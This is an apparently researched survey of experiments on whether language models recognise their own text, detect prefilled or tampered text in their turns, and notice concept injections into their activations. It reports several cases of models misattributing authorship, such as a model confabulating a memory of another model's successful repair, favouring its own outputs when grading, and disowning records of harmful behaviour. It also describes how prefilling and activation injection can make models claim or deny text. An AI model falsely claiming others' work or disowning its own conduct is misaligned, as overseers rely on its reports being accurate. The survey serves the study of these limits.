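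Someone who discovers that the developer's label was wrong can still use the report as information about the other model. Relabelling a generic forecast would not help, because on average it fits no other model any better.

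## Experiments on whether language models recognise their own text

To test whether a model mistakes other systems' writing for its own, researchers show it a text and ask if it is the author. The model's own samples usually come from a separate conversation that it can't remember, so *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of what models know about themselves, calls the task "amnesic authorship attribution". To succeed, the model has to recognise its own writing habits, as a person who had forgotten writing a paragraph might recognise it by its commas.

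### Early success and early doubts

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to pick out their own summaries. Sometimes a model saw its summary next to one by a person or another model, and sometimes it saw a single summary. Without further training, GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, but the other two models were close to chance on single summaries. Further training made models very good at the task. Models that recognised their own summaries better also tended to prefer them, which is a problem when a model is used to grade other models' work.

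Davidson and colleagues used different questions later that year and found no consistent self-recognition. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the models they tested picked whichever answer seemed best, regardless of which model had written it. If models do this, a model that writes better than the others will seem to recognise its own text, while a weaker model will repeatedly mistake the others' text for its own.

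### Models that nearly always give the same answer

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models whether they had written each of 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500 words. Each model had written a tenth of each set, so it could have scored 90% by always answering "no". The average score was 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. GPT-5, Grok 4 and the DeepSeek and Qwen models claimed almost none of the texts, while GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half. In one explanation, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea", a reason for caution that would apply equally to any text.

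When the models had to choose the author from a list of all ten, they were right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. They attributed 98% of the long texts to GPT and Claude models, which had written only 40% of them. Their reasoning suggests that they associated good writing with these families. GPT-5 also ruled out its own name on the mistaken grounds that GPT-5 had not been released.

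Many researchers use balanced accuracy to avoid rewarding models that always give the same answer. It is the average of two rates: the share of its own texts that a model says it wrote, and the share of other texts that it says it didn't write. A model that says it wrote every text, or none of them, scores 50% however many are its own.

Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, used this measure to test whether five models could recognise their own Python code. The scores ranged from 49% to 58%. GPT-5 never claimed a solution as its own in 1,668 trials, so its denials carried no information. Grok 4 Fast got the highest score, on a set of data-analysis problems, by claiming 89% of its own solutions and 72% of other models', so its claims were only weak evidence that it had written the code.

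### Length, quality and familiarity

Barkhordar and Thapa also showed models two solutions to the same problem and asked which was theirs. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 84% of the time when the other solution came from DeepSeek-V3, but only 32% of the time when it came from GPT-5. Haiku's code was usually longer than DeepSeek's and shorter than GPT-5's. Across 14 such pairings, a model's accuracy correlated .93 with how often its own solution was the longer one.

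GPT-5 picked its own code over Grok's 82% of the time, but this fell to 45% when the researchers removed comments and documentation and standardised the variable names. A simple program trained on examples could still tell the two models' code apart 94% of the time, so the code contained evidence of which model had written it that GPT-5 did not use.

A model can also detect a real difference in style and draw the wrong conclusion from it. When asked which of two solutions Claude Opus 4.6 had written, GPT-5.3-Codex was right only 8% of the time, far below chance. It usually credited Claude with the better-documented solution. It may have been relying on the habits of other Claude models, since Claude Haiku 4.5 documented almost everything in this test and Opus 4.6 almost nothing. It may also have assumed that Claude was the better programmer. A model with an outdated idea of its own style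 could make the same mistake about itself and consistently claim the wrong text as its own.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tried to explain why earlier studies had disagreed. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, answers to safety-related questions, and code. Models generally did better when they could compare two texts than when they judged one. They also tended to choose the same text when asked which one they had written as when asked which one was better. A model was more accurate when the other text came from a model that people rated lower, and often did worse than chance when it came from a model that people rated higher.

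Quality explained only part of the results. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how each model would do against an equally well-rated rival. When models compared two texts, they beat chance in 21 of the 23 set-ups tested (some models were counted twice, with and without written reasoning). When a model judged a single text that appeared as its own earlier turn, only 8 of 12 set-ups were above chance, and all 12 were within five percentage points of it. The researchers did not control for length or correctness, which can differ between equally rated texts. Many models probably have some ability to recognise their own writing, though often too little to be useful.

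Training can also change which text a model claims to have written. St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to identify writing by another model, Qwen, as its own. When it later ranked answers from many models, it placed Qwen's answers, which it had learned to claim falsely, an average of 1.14 places higher than before.

Familiarity is a less obvious clue. A model's own text consists mostly of words it would have given a high probability. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five open models, including Llama 3.1 70B, read their own and one another's answers to the same questions. Every model predicted what would come next with more certainty when reading its own answers. The version of Llama not yet trained as an assistant showed no such difference.

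Familiarity is a private clue in a sense, like the clue a model has to its own temperature. But a famous passage seen many times in training would also be familiar, whoever wrote it. It is also unclear whether models use familiarity when asked who wrote a text. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that the model could recognise its own text, but that the probability it assigned to a text did not predict its answers. By strengthening one pattern in the model's internal activity, they raised the share of other authors' texts that it identified as its own from about 35% to about 80%. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports signs of authorship throughout the networks it examined, but a model's answers need not depend on them.

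### Foreign text among the model's own words

The texts in the studies so far usually had a single author. Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, in *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* (2025), had six models write stories, changed part of each story, and asked the model that wrote it to identify the changed part. Across 36,000 stories, the models did consistently better than chance. They did worse on longer stories and when the change came near the beginning or the end. The task doesn't necessarily require self-knowledge, because any careful reader might notice the change in style.

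A model asked whether it wrote its latest answer may also be able to draw on what it had been about to say. G. and Lindsey investigated this in Llama 3.1 70B. For example, they asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and then to report whether the start of the answer was its own. The model seems to form an intention to write about a particular food while reading the question. When they replaced its internal record of the question with one from a question about haggis, it disowned an answer it had freely written about another food. They could produce such a false denial for all eight topics they tried. When they instead made the record match an opening that the model had not written and had previously disowned, it usually claimed the opening as its own. The familiarity signal played no part in these reports.

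*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also concludes, from experiments that combined planted words with concept injection, that models compare the text with their earlier intentions. Reports based on this comparison don't rely on the text alone, so Zakharova's argument doesn't cover them. But they can still involve misidentification, since G. and Lindsey got the model to disown its own words.

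The most detailed study of foreign text in a model's own turn is *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, June 2026), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and their collaborators. They asked eight models to choose between trivial alternatives, such as indie games and blockbusters, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way all seven times. They then prefilled its turn with an argument for the option it didn't prefer, let it continue, and asked whether its earlier text was all its own. The model had to answer "me" or "not me".

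Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 35% of the foreign passages of reasoning but only 9% of the complete foreign answers from an earlier turn. It never disowned its own text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disowned 89% of the foreign reasoning, but for some kinds of text it also disowned up to 4% of its own text. Four of the eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, almost never disowned anything.

The result depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on foreign reasoning rose to 96%. It did worse when the question didn't mention that someone might have inserted text. In a separate experiment, 14 models simply continued conversations in which researchers had replaced a turn, and fewer than 1% of any model's continuations mentioned tampering. We therefore can't assume that a model is claiming to have written everything in its turn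 just because it doesn't mention tampering.

### Saying "not me" and returning to one's usual answer

A model can also respond to foreign text by returning to its usual answer. Opus 4.5 did this in 49% of trials with foreign reasoning, more often than it said "not me". It often did one without the other. With complete foreign answers, it returned to its usual choice without disowning the text in 28% of trials. When the foreign text was only the opening of an answer, it more often did the reverse, disowning the opening but still going along with it in 28% of trials.

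Wang and colleagues found that different features of the foreign text affected whether a model disowned it and whether the model returned to its usual answer. When another model had reworded the text, the odds that Opus 4.5 would disown it were almost five times higher, but it was hardly more likely to return to its usual answer. When the text argued against its usual choice, the odds of returning to that choice were about 32 times higher, while the odds of disowning the text were less than twice as high. So a return to the usual answer mostly shows that a model has a stable preference, and is weak evidence that it noticed the text was foreign.

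Disowning depended largely on style. When the foreign text was in pirate dialect, Opus 4.5 disowned 93% of it and Sonnet 4.5 nearly all of it, but DeepSeek V3 still claimed every passage. The experiment's format may also have helped Opus 4.5 disown foreign reasoning. In 97% of its explanations for disowning such text, it mentioned an unusual structure, chiefly that the reasoning was visible, which is rare when it answers casual questions. These explanations are first-person reports and could be confabulated, but the effect of rewording is independent evidence that style matters.

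On more serious questions, Opus 4.5 rejected foreign answers more often but hardly ever denied having written them. For example, after a foreign answer that waking a niece for school was unacceptable, the model wrote that it was acceptable and that its first response "was overthinking it to an absurd degree". It rejected a bad answer but treated it as its own. In the Swedish experiment on speech, some people similarly corrected a planted word as if they had misspoken.

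### Claiming successful work

Wang and colleagues also showed models complete records of attempts to fix software bugs, some by the model itself and some by others. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim an attempt as their own if it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro misidentified a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its own and confabulated a memory of it, writing, "I remember the whole thinking process."

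Models may also disown text because it describes bad behaviour. Opus 4.5 said "not me" to 88% of records in which an AI agent was doing something seriously harmful. The researchers had no comparable records of Opus 4.5 itself behaving this way, so we don't know whether it would have disowned those too.

A model may give the correct answer for an irrelevant reason. The testing software had left hidden formatting tags in some of GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited these tags as proof that it hadn't written the messages. No model was reliable across all the tasks. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on the software records and 52% on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41% on the records and 74% on the chats.

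### How far to trust "me" and "not me"

Opus 4.5's results on foreign reasoning show how different the two answers can be. It had a balanced accuracy of 67.6% and no false alarms. If *d* is the share of foreign passages that it disowned, then (*d* + 100%)/2 = 67.6%, so *d* is about 35%.

Suppose a model judges 100 of its own passages and 100 written by others. It says "not me" to 35 of the others' passages and to none of its own, so every "not me" is correct. It says "me" to the remaining 165 passages, but it wrote only 100 of them, so only 61% of these answers are correct.

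"Me" answers become less reliable as foreign text becomes more common. If *s* is the share of foreign passages, the proportion of "me" answers that are correct is (1 − *s*)/(1 − *s* + 0.65*s*). The reliability of "not me" depends on whether the true rate of false alarms is exactly zero, which no experiment can establish. If Opus 4.5 judged one passage of its own for each of the 652 questions it answered consistently, a true rate of up to about 0.5% would be compatible with seeing no false alarms. The last column assumes that rate.

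| Share of foreign passages | "Me" correct | "Not me" correct, no false alarms | "Not me" correct, 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 100% | 42% |
| 10% | 93% | 100% | 89% |
| 50% | 61% | 100% | 99% |
| 90% | 15% | 100% | over 99% |

The 99% in the first row is not impressive, because someone who assumed, without asking the model, that every passage was its own would also be right 99% of the time. Whatever the share of foreign text, a "me" from Opus 4.5 multiplies the odds that the passage is its own by only about 1.5. When foreign text is very rare, "not me" also becomes much less reliable, because even a tiny rate of false alarms on the model's own text can produce more denials than the foreign passages do.

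These numbers apply only to one kind of text and one way of asking. Opus 4.5 denied writing 9% of complete foreign answers, and if half the texts were foreign, only 52% of its "me" answers would be correct. For Sonnet 4.5 and foreign reasoning, about 90% would be correct.

In the experiments on people's memory for ideas, "mine" deserved more trust than "not mine", while for Opus 4.5 the denials deserved more trust. For Claude Opus 4.6 on the software records, "me" was again the more trustworthy answer. It answered "not me" almost every time, even for most of its own successful work. With the original wording of the question, its balanced accuracy was 54.3%. If we assume that it answered "not me" for all the work by other models, it must have answered "me" for only about 9% of its own. If half the records were its own, every "me" would then be correct, but only 52% of its "not me" answers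 would be.

The 100% for "me" assumes that Opus 4.6 disowned all of the other models' work. If it had disowned only 95%, about 73% of its "me" answers would be correct at the same balanced accuracy, still well above the figure for "not me". When the question explained how text can be inserted and what signs to look for, Opus 4.6's balanced accuracy on the same records rose to 86%.

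## Experiments that alter a model's internal state and ask what it notices

There is usually no record of where a model's internal states came from, but researchers can test its reports by creating a state themselves. In concept injection, they add the activation pattern for a known concept, such as bread, to a model's internal activity while it runs, then ask the model what it notices. Because they know what they added, they can check separately whether the model detects the change, identifies the concept, and attributes it to the right source.

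### How concept injection works

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer reads a long list of numbers, called activations, and changes it slightly before passing it on. A concept corresponds roughly to a pattern in these numbers. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, introduced concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in October 2025. For bread, the procedure is as follows:

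1. Ask the model to tell you about bread, and record its activations at one layer just before it answers.
2. Subtract the average activations for the same request about other words. The remainder, *v*, is the pattern for bread.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that you can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. While it reads this question and answers, change the activations at the chosen layer from *h* to *h* + *αv*, where *α* is the strength of the injection.
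5. Ask the same question on other trials without changing anything.

Lindsey proposed four criteria for introspective awareness in a model. The model's description of its state must be true (accuracy). The description must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description (grounding). The state must influence the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written (internality). The model must also represent internally that it is in the state, not just put the state into words (metacognitive representation).

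The last criterion is needed because a state can cause a model to report it correctly without the model recognising anything before it finishes speaking. Suppose researchers activate the pattern for love and ask a model what it is thinking about. It begins "I am thinking about", as it would anyway, and the pattern then makes "love" the most likely next word. Lindsey therefore asked whether there was an injected thought at all, because a pattern for bread makes "bread" more likely but has no obvious tendency to produce "yes". Lindsey accepts that this is only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

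### That something happened

Lindsey tested nine Claude models on 50 words. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent and said yes before naming the right concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at the best strength, about two-thirds of the way through the network. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

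The models usually missed weak injections, and strong ones could take over the answer, as when an injection of "dust" led to a remark about a faint speck of dust. Sometimes a model denied noticing anything but used the concept in its denial. After an injection of "ocean", one model said there was no injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In another trial, the model denied an injection, wrote the word "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason, and then changed its answer to yes. The second answer doesn't meet the internality criterion, because the model had learned about the injection by reading its own words.

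Even successful answers contained claims that nobody could check, for example that the thought felt "overly intense". Lindsey suspects that many of these details are confabulated. A single answer can therefore contain both a report that depends on the model's state and an invented description of what that state was like.

An injection might also make a model more inclined to say yes to any question. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) argues that this bias could explain success on yes-or-no questions about injections. Lindsey had tried to rule this out by injecting the same patterns while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model did not say yes more often.

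Outside researchers can't alter Claude's activations, so they have repeated the experiment on open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B on 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

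They also used stricter controls than Lindsey's. With injections at many layers, Qwen said yes as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about itself. They therefore concentrated on layers where it said yes more often about itself. Even there, with one setting, Qwen claimed in 29% of answers to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than either of these, so a tendency to say yes probably explains some of its detections, but not all.

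### What it was

Lindsey's 20% figure counts only cases where a model both noticed an injection and named the concept. The figure doesn't show whether the model found the name by examining its own state, because injecting the concept of bread also makes any model more likely to write "bread". Lederman and Mahowald looked at what models said when they noticed an injection but got the concept wrong. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those wrong guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words unrelated to the injected concept.

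Three further experiments suggest that noticing an injection and naming the injected concept are separate processes. In one, the researchers replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the concept word, such as "Bread". At the layers where this helped Qwen most, it raised the rate of noticing by 11.4 percentage points and the rate of correct naming by 17.7. In another, they stopped the injection when the question ended. Qwen still noticed it about as often, but mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was at a middle or late layer. In the third, wrong guesses came about 12 words into an answer, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. The first word of the answer often showed whether Qwen had detected an injection.

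Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models detect an anomaly but not its content. A model then guesses the content, and if the injection continues for long enough, it causes the model to produce the right word. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may notice something about their own processing and then make up the rest. If Qwen says "apple" after an injection of bread, it is right that something happened to it but wrong about the content of the thought, which is a mispredication. The injection can also cause Qwen to answer "bread" correctly, but Qwen may not have recognised the concept before saying it.

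This may not be true of every model. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested six models that process both images and text. Under the same injection, Gemma-3-27B gave the exact concept word in 31.3% of trials when asked about injected thoughts, but in only 3.3% when asked for the first word that came to mind. If Gemma had named concepts only because the injection made it more likely to say the word, the two questions should have given more similar results. The comparison is imperfect because a request for any word may produce a stock answer. When Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen to name a word, without any injection, it gave "apple" a probability of 97%. Of the other five models that Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues tested, four named the concept less often when asked about thoughts than when asked for the first word, and the fifth did not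 follow the comparison prompt.

### Signals that do not reach the answer

A model may also carry information about an injection that doesn't appear in its answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, and stopped before asking about them. A model stores some of the results of processing earlier tokens for later use. Qwen could detect the injection only through these stored results, since its activations were no longer being altered and the text was the same in every trial.

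With a plain description of the experiment, an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the researchers added the summary of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a model could in principle read its own earlier states, an injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used the logit lens, a technique that converts the activity at an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next token, to see what the network would have answered if it had stopped there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of the 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three. When the researchers gave the model a list of nine concepts, the activity at layer 62 identified the injected concept in 99.9% of cases for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object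 that such readings show only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this.

Qwen's accuracy depended on the prompt's wording in ways that are hard to explain. When asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", it reached a balanced accuracy of 68% to 84%, with the best result when the prompt included long, meaningless filler text. The document that helped Qwen lowered Llama-3.3-70B's balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Injections also shifted Qwen's answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points, so part of the effect may come from general uncertainty.

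*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the missing signal. In Gemma-3-27B, the researchers found a group of features, or recurring patterns of activity, that normally push the model towards answering "No". They call these features gates. An injection activates many other features in the layers just after it, each sensitive to a different kind of disturbance. Together these suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes". When the researchers reset the gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model's ability to name the concept after a prefilled "yes" fell less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that noticing and naming are largely separate.

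The default "No" seems to come from the training that turns a network into an assistant. Before this training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one. OLMo-3.1-32B could first tell trials with an injection from trials without one after a stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers. But the training also seems to suppress some of what a model could report. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activity associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate at a lower strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single pattern that they had trained for the purpose raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms. A model that says it noticed nothing may therefore be repeating a trained denial, as it may when it denies being conscious.

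Researchers don't yet agree on which parts of a network let a model notice these changes. Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) made much difference in Gemma. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead traced the ability to a small circuit of attention heads that recurs in three families of models.

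### Where it came from

A model that notices a concept in its activity might mistake it for a word it has read. To test for this, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept over the tokens of a sentence as Claude models read it, then asked them either to name the word they were thinking about or to copy out the sentence. All the models gave both answers correctly well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 again did best. The models could access the concept and the text separately, but each prompt specified which one to report.

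Models can also represent a concept while writing about something else, without any injection. When Lindsey told them to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, their activations matched the pattern for aquariums more closely than when he told them not to. Even when he told them not to, the match was often closer than it was for unrelated words. This shows some control over an internal state, but the models did not have to report on it.

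In May 2026, Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an injection from an ordinary influence. They point out that in Lindsey's experiment, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model that could detect only the second would still score well. They added trials in which they left the model's activations unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

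When models could choose only between an injected thought and no injection, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's result, but they also often reported an injection when only the prompt had pushed them towards a concept. That answer is defensible when the only alternative is to say that nothing happened. A fairer test added a third option, manipulation through the text. On this test, Llama did about as well as chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also passed the test with two options and failed the one with three.

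Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar limit. They altered their Qwen model's activations to inject a concept but told it that they had retrained it to favour one, and it detected the injections about as well as before. These models seem to notice that their state is unusual without knowing why. This is a mistake about what kind of thing caused the state, not a misidentification, because the model does not confuse itself with anyone else.

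A model might pass this test and still lack a second-order representation (a state that represents another of the model's states), which Singh and colleagues require for introspection in the strong sense. They compare a model that has one to a program that can obtain descriptions of the values in a computer's memory as well as use them. They have no direct test for such a representation, but they suggest what would count as evidence. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, not merely to a cue such as unusually large activations, and other parts of the network should use it, for instance to make the model more cautious.

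Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that they never claimed to have found second-order monitoring. They also question Singh and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' own experiment, the model's balanced accuracy was 55% with no added document and 79% to 94% with any of the documents they tried. This suggests that a failure with one prompt is weak evidence of what a model can do, though it doesn't answer the point about confusing injections with prompts. The features that Macar and colleagues found respond to many kinds of disturbance, as Singh and colleagues' first suggestion requires. But a simple anomaly detector would do the same, and nobody has shown that these features represent the model's processing *as* its own.

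Images provide another way to test whether a model knows where a concept came from. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues showed Gemma-3-27B a plain grey image, injected a concept, and asked what it saw and whether it had an injected thought. The same concept could appear as a thought or as something in the picture:

| What the researchers did | Named only as a thought | Reported as visible |
|---|---|---|
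| Injected a concept while the model answered | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| Same, without saying that injected thoughts are separate from the image | 10.0% | 65% |
| Same, with an introduction adapted from Lindsey's | 0% | 52% |
| Injected a pattern taken from pictures where the model processes the image | 0% | 46.7% |

The grey image made the task easier. When the picture showed another object, Gemma correctly named the injected concept as a thought in only 2.7% of trials. The confusion also affected ordinary tasks. When the researchers injected an object's visual pattern into the part of Gemma's activity that represents the image, Gemma mentioned the absent object in 87% of its captions for real photographs.

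Gemma also made the reverse mistake of reporting an injected thought when there was none. With the standard prompt, it gave only three false alarms in 972 trials, but with a paraphrase, it gave them for 93% of pictures. The thoughts it reported were associations with the picture's subject, such as "loyalty" for a dog. A low false-alarm rate with one prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's "yes" will be reliable with another.

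### Whose word it was

Unlike these experiments, Lindsey's planted-word experiment involved asking a model whether it had done something itself. He showed the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically said, correctly, that it was an accident.

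In other trials, Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread while the model was processing the original sentence, before the planted answer. Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. In one published example it gave its reason confidently, while in another it started to explain, found its explanation bizarre, and backed down. Lindsey counted both as accepting the word. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Opus 4.1 disowned the planted word less often when the injected concept matched the word than when it was random. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, but many of the other models showed it to some extent.

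The text was the same with and without the injection, so a model that judged only by rereading the conversation would have given the same answer both times. Injecting the pattern during the question, after the planted word, had no similar effect, which suggests that Lindsey's earlier injection did not work by making bread seem a sensible thing to say when the question came. The model seems to have compared the word with a record of its own earlier activity, which contained something like a plan to say it. This comparison depended most on a layer just over halfway through the network, whereas noticing an injection depended on a later one. The two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms, so a model that is good at one may be bad at the other.

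The same result shows that researchers can make a model claim a word it did not choose. They had supplied both the word and the apparent plan, and the model claimed the word because the two matched. In the choice-blindness experiments, people accepted an outcome that did not match their earlier choice, whereas here the experimenter changed the record of the choice to fit the outcome. Looking inward made the model's answer worse. Without the injected pattern, it correctly disowned the word, and a person reading the transcript would have had no reason to change that answer.

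The model's position is closer to Ruth's when she has a memory from Tomas's brain and claims to have typed his paragraph. Both rely on private evidence that normally comes from the right source, and neither can tell that this time it doesn't. The model would be wrong to claim the answer even if it really did intend to say "bread" for a moment, because the word would have appeared there whatever it intended. One might say it did have that intention, because the injected state became its own simply by occurring in its network, as Coliva says of a pain that begins in someone else's brain.

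Faking a plan this way is harder than planting a word, because it requires access to the network's activations. Only Anthropic has this access for Claude, but anyone who runs an open model on their own computers could do both.
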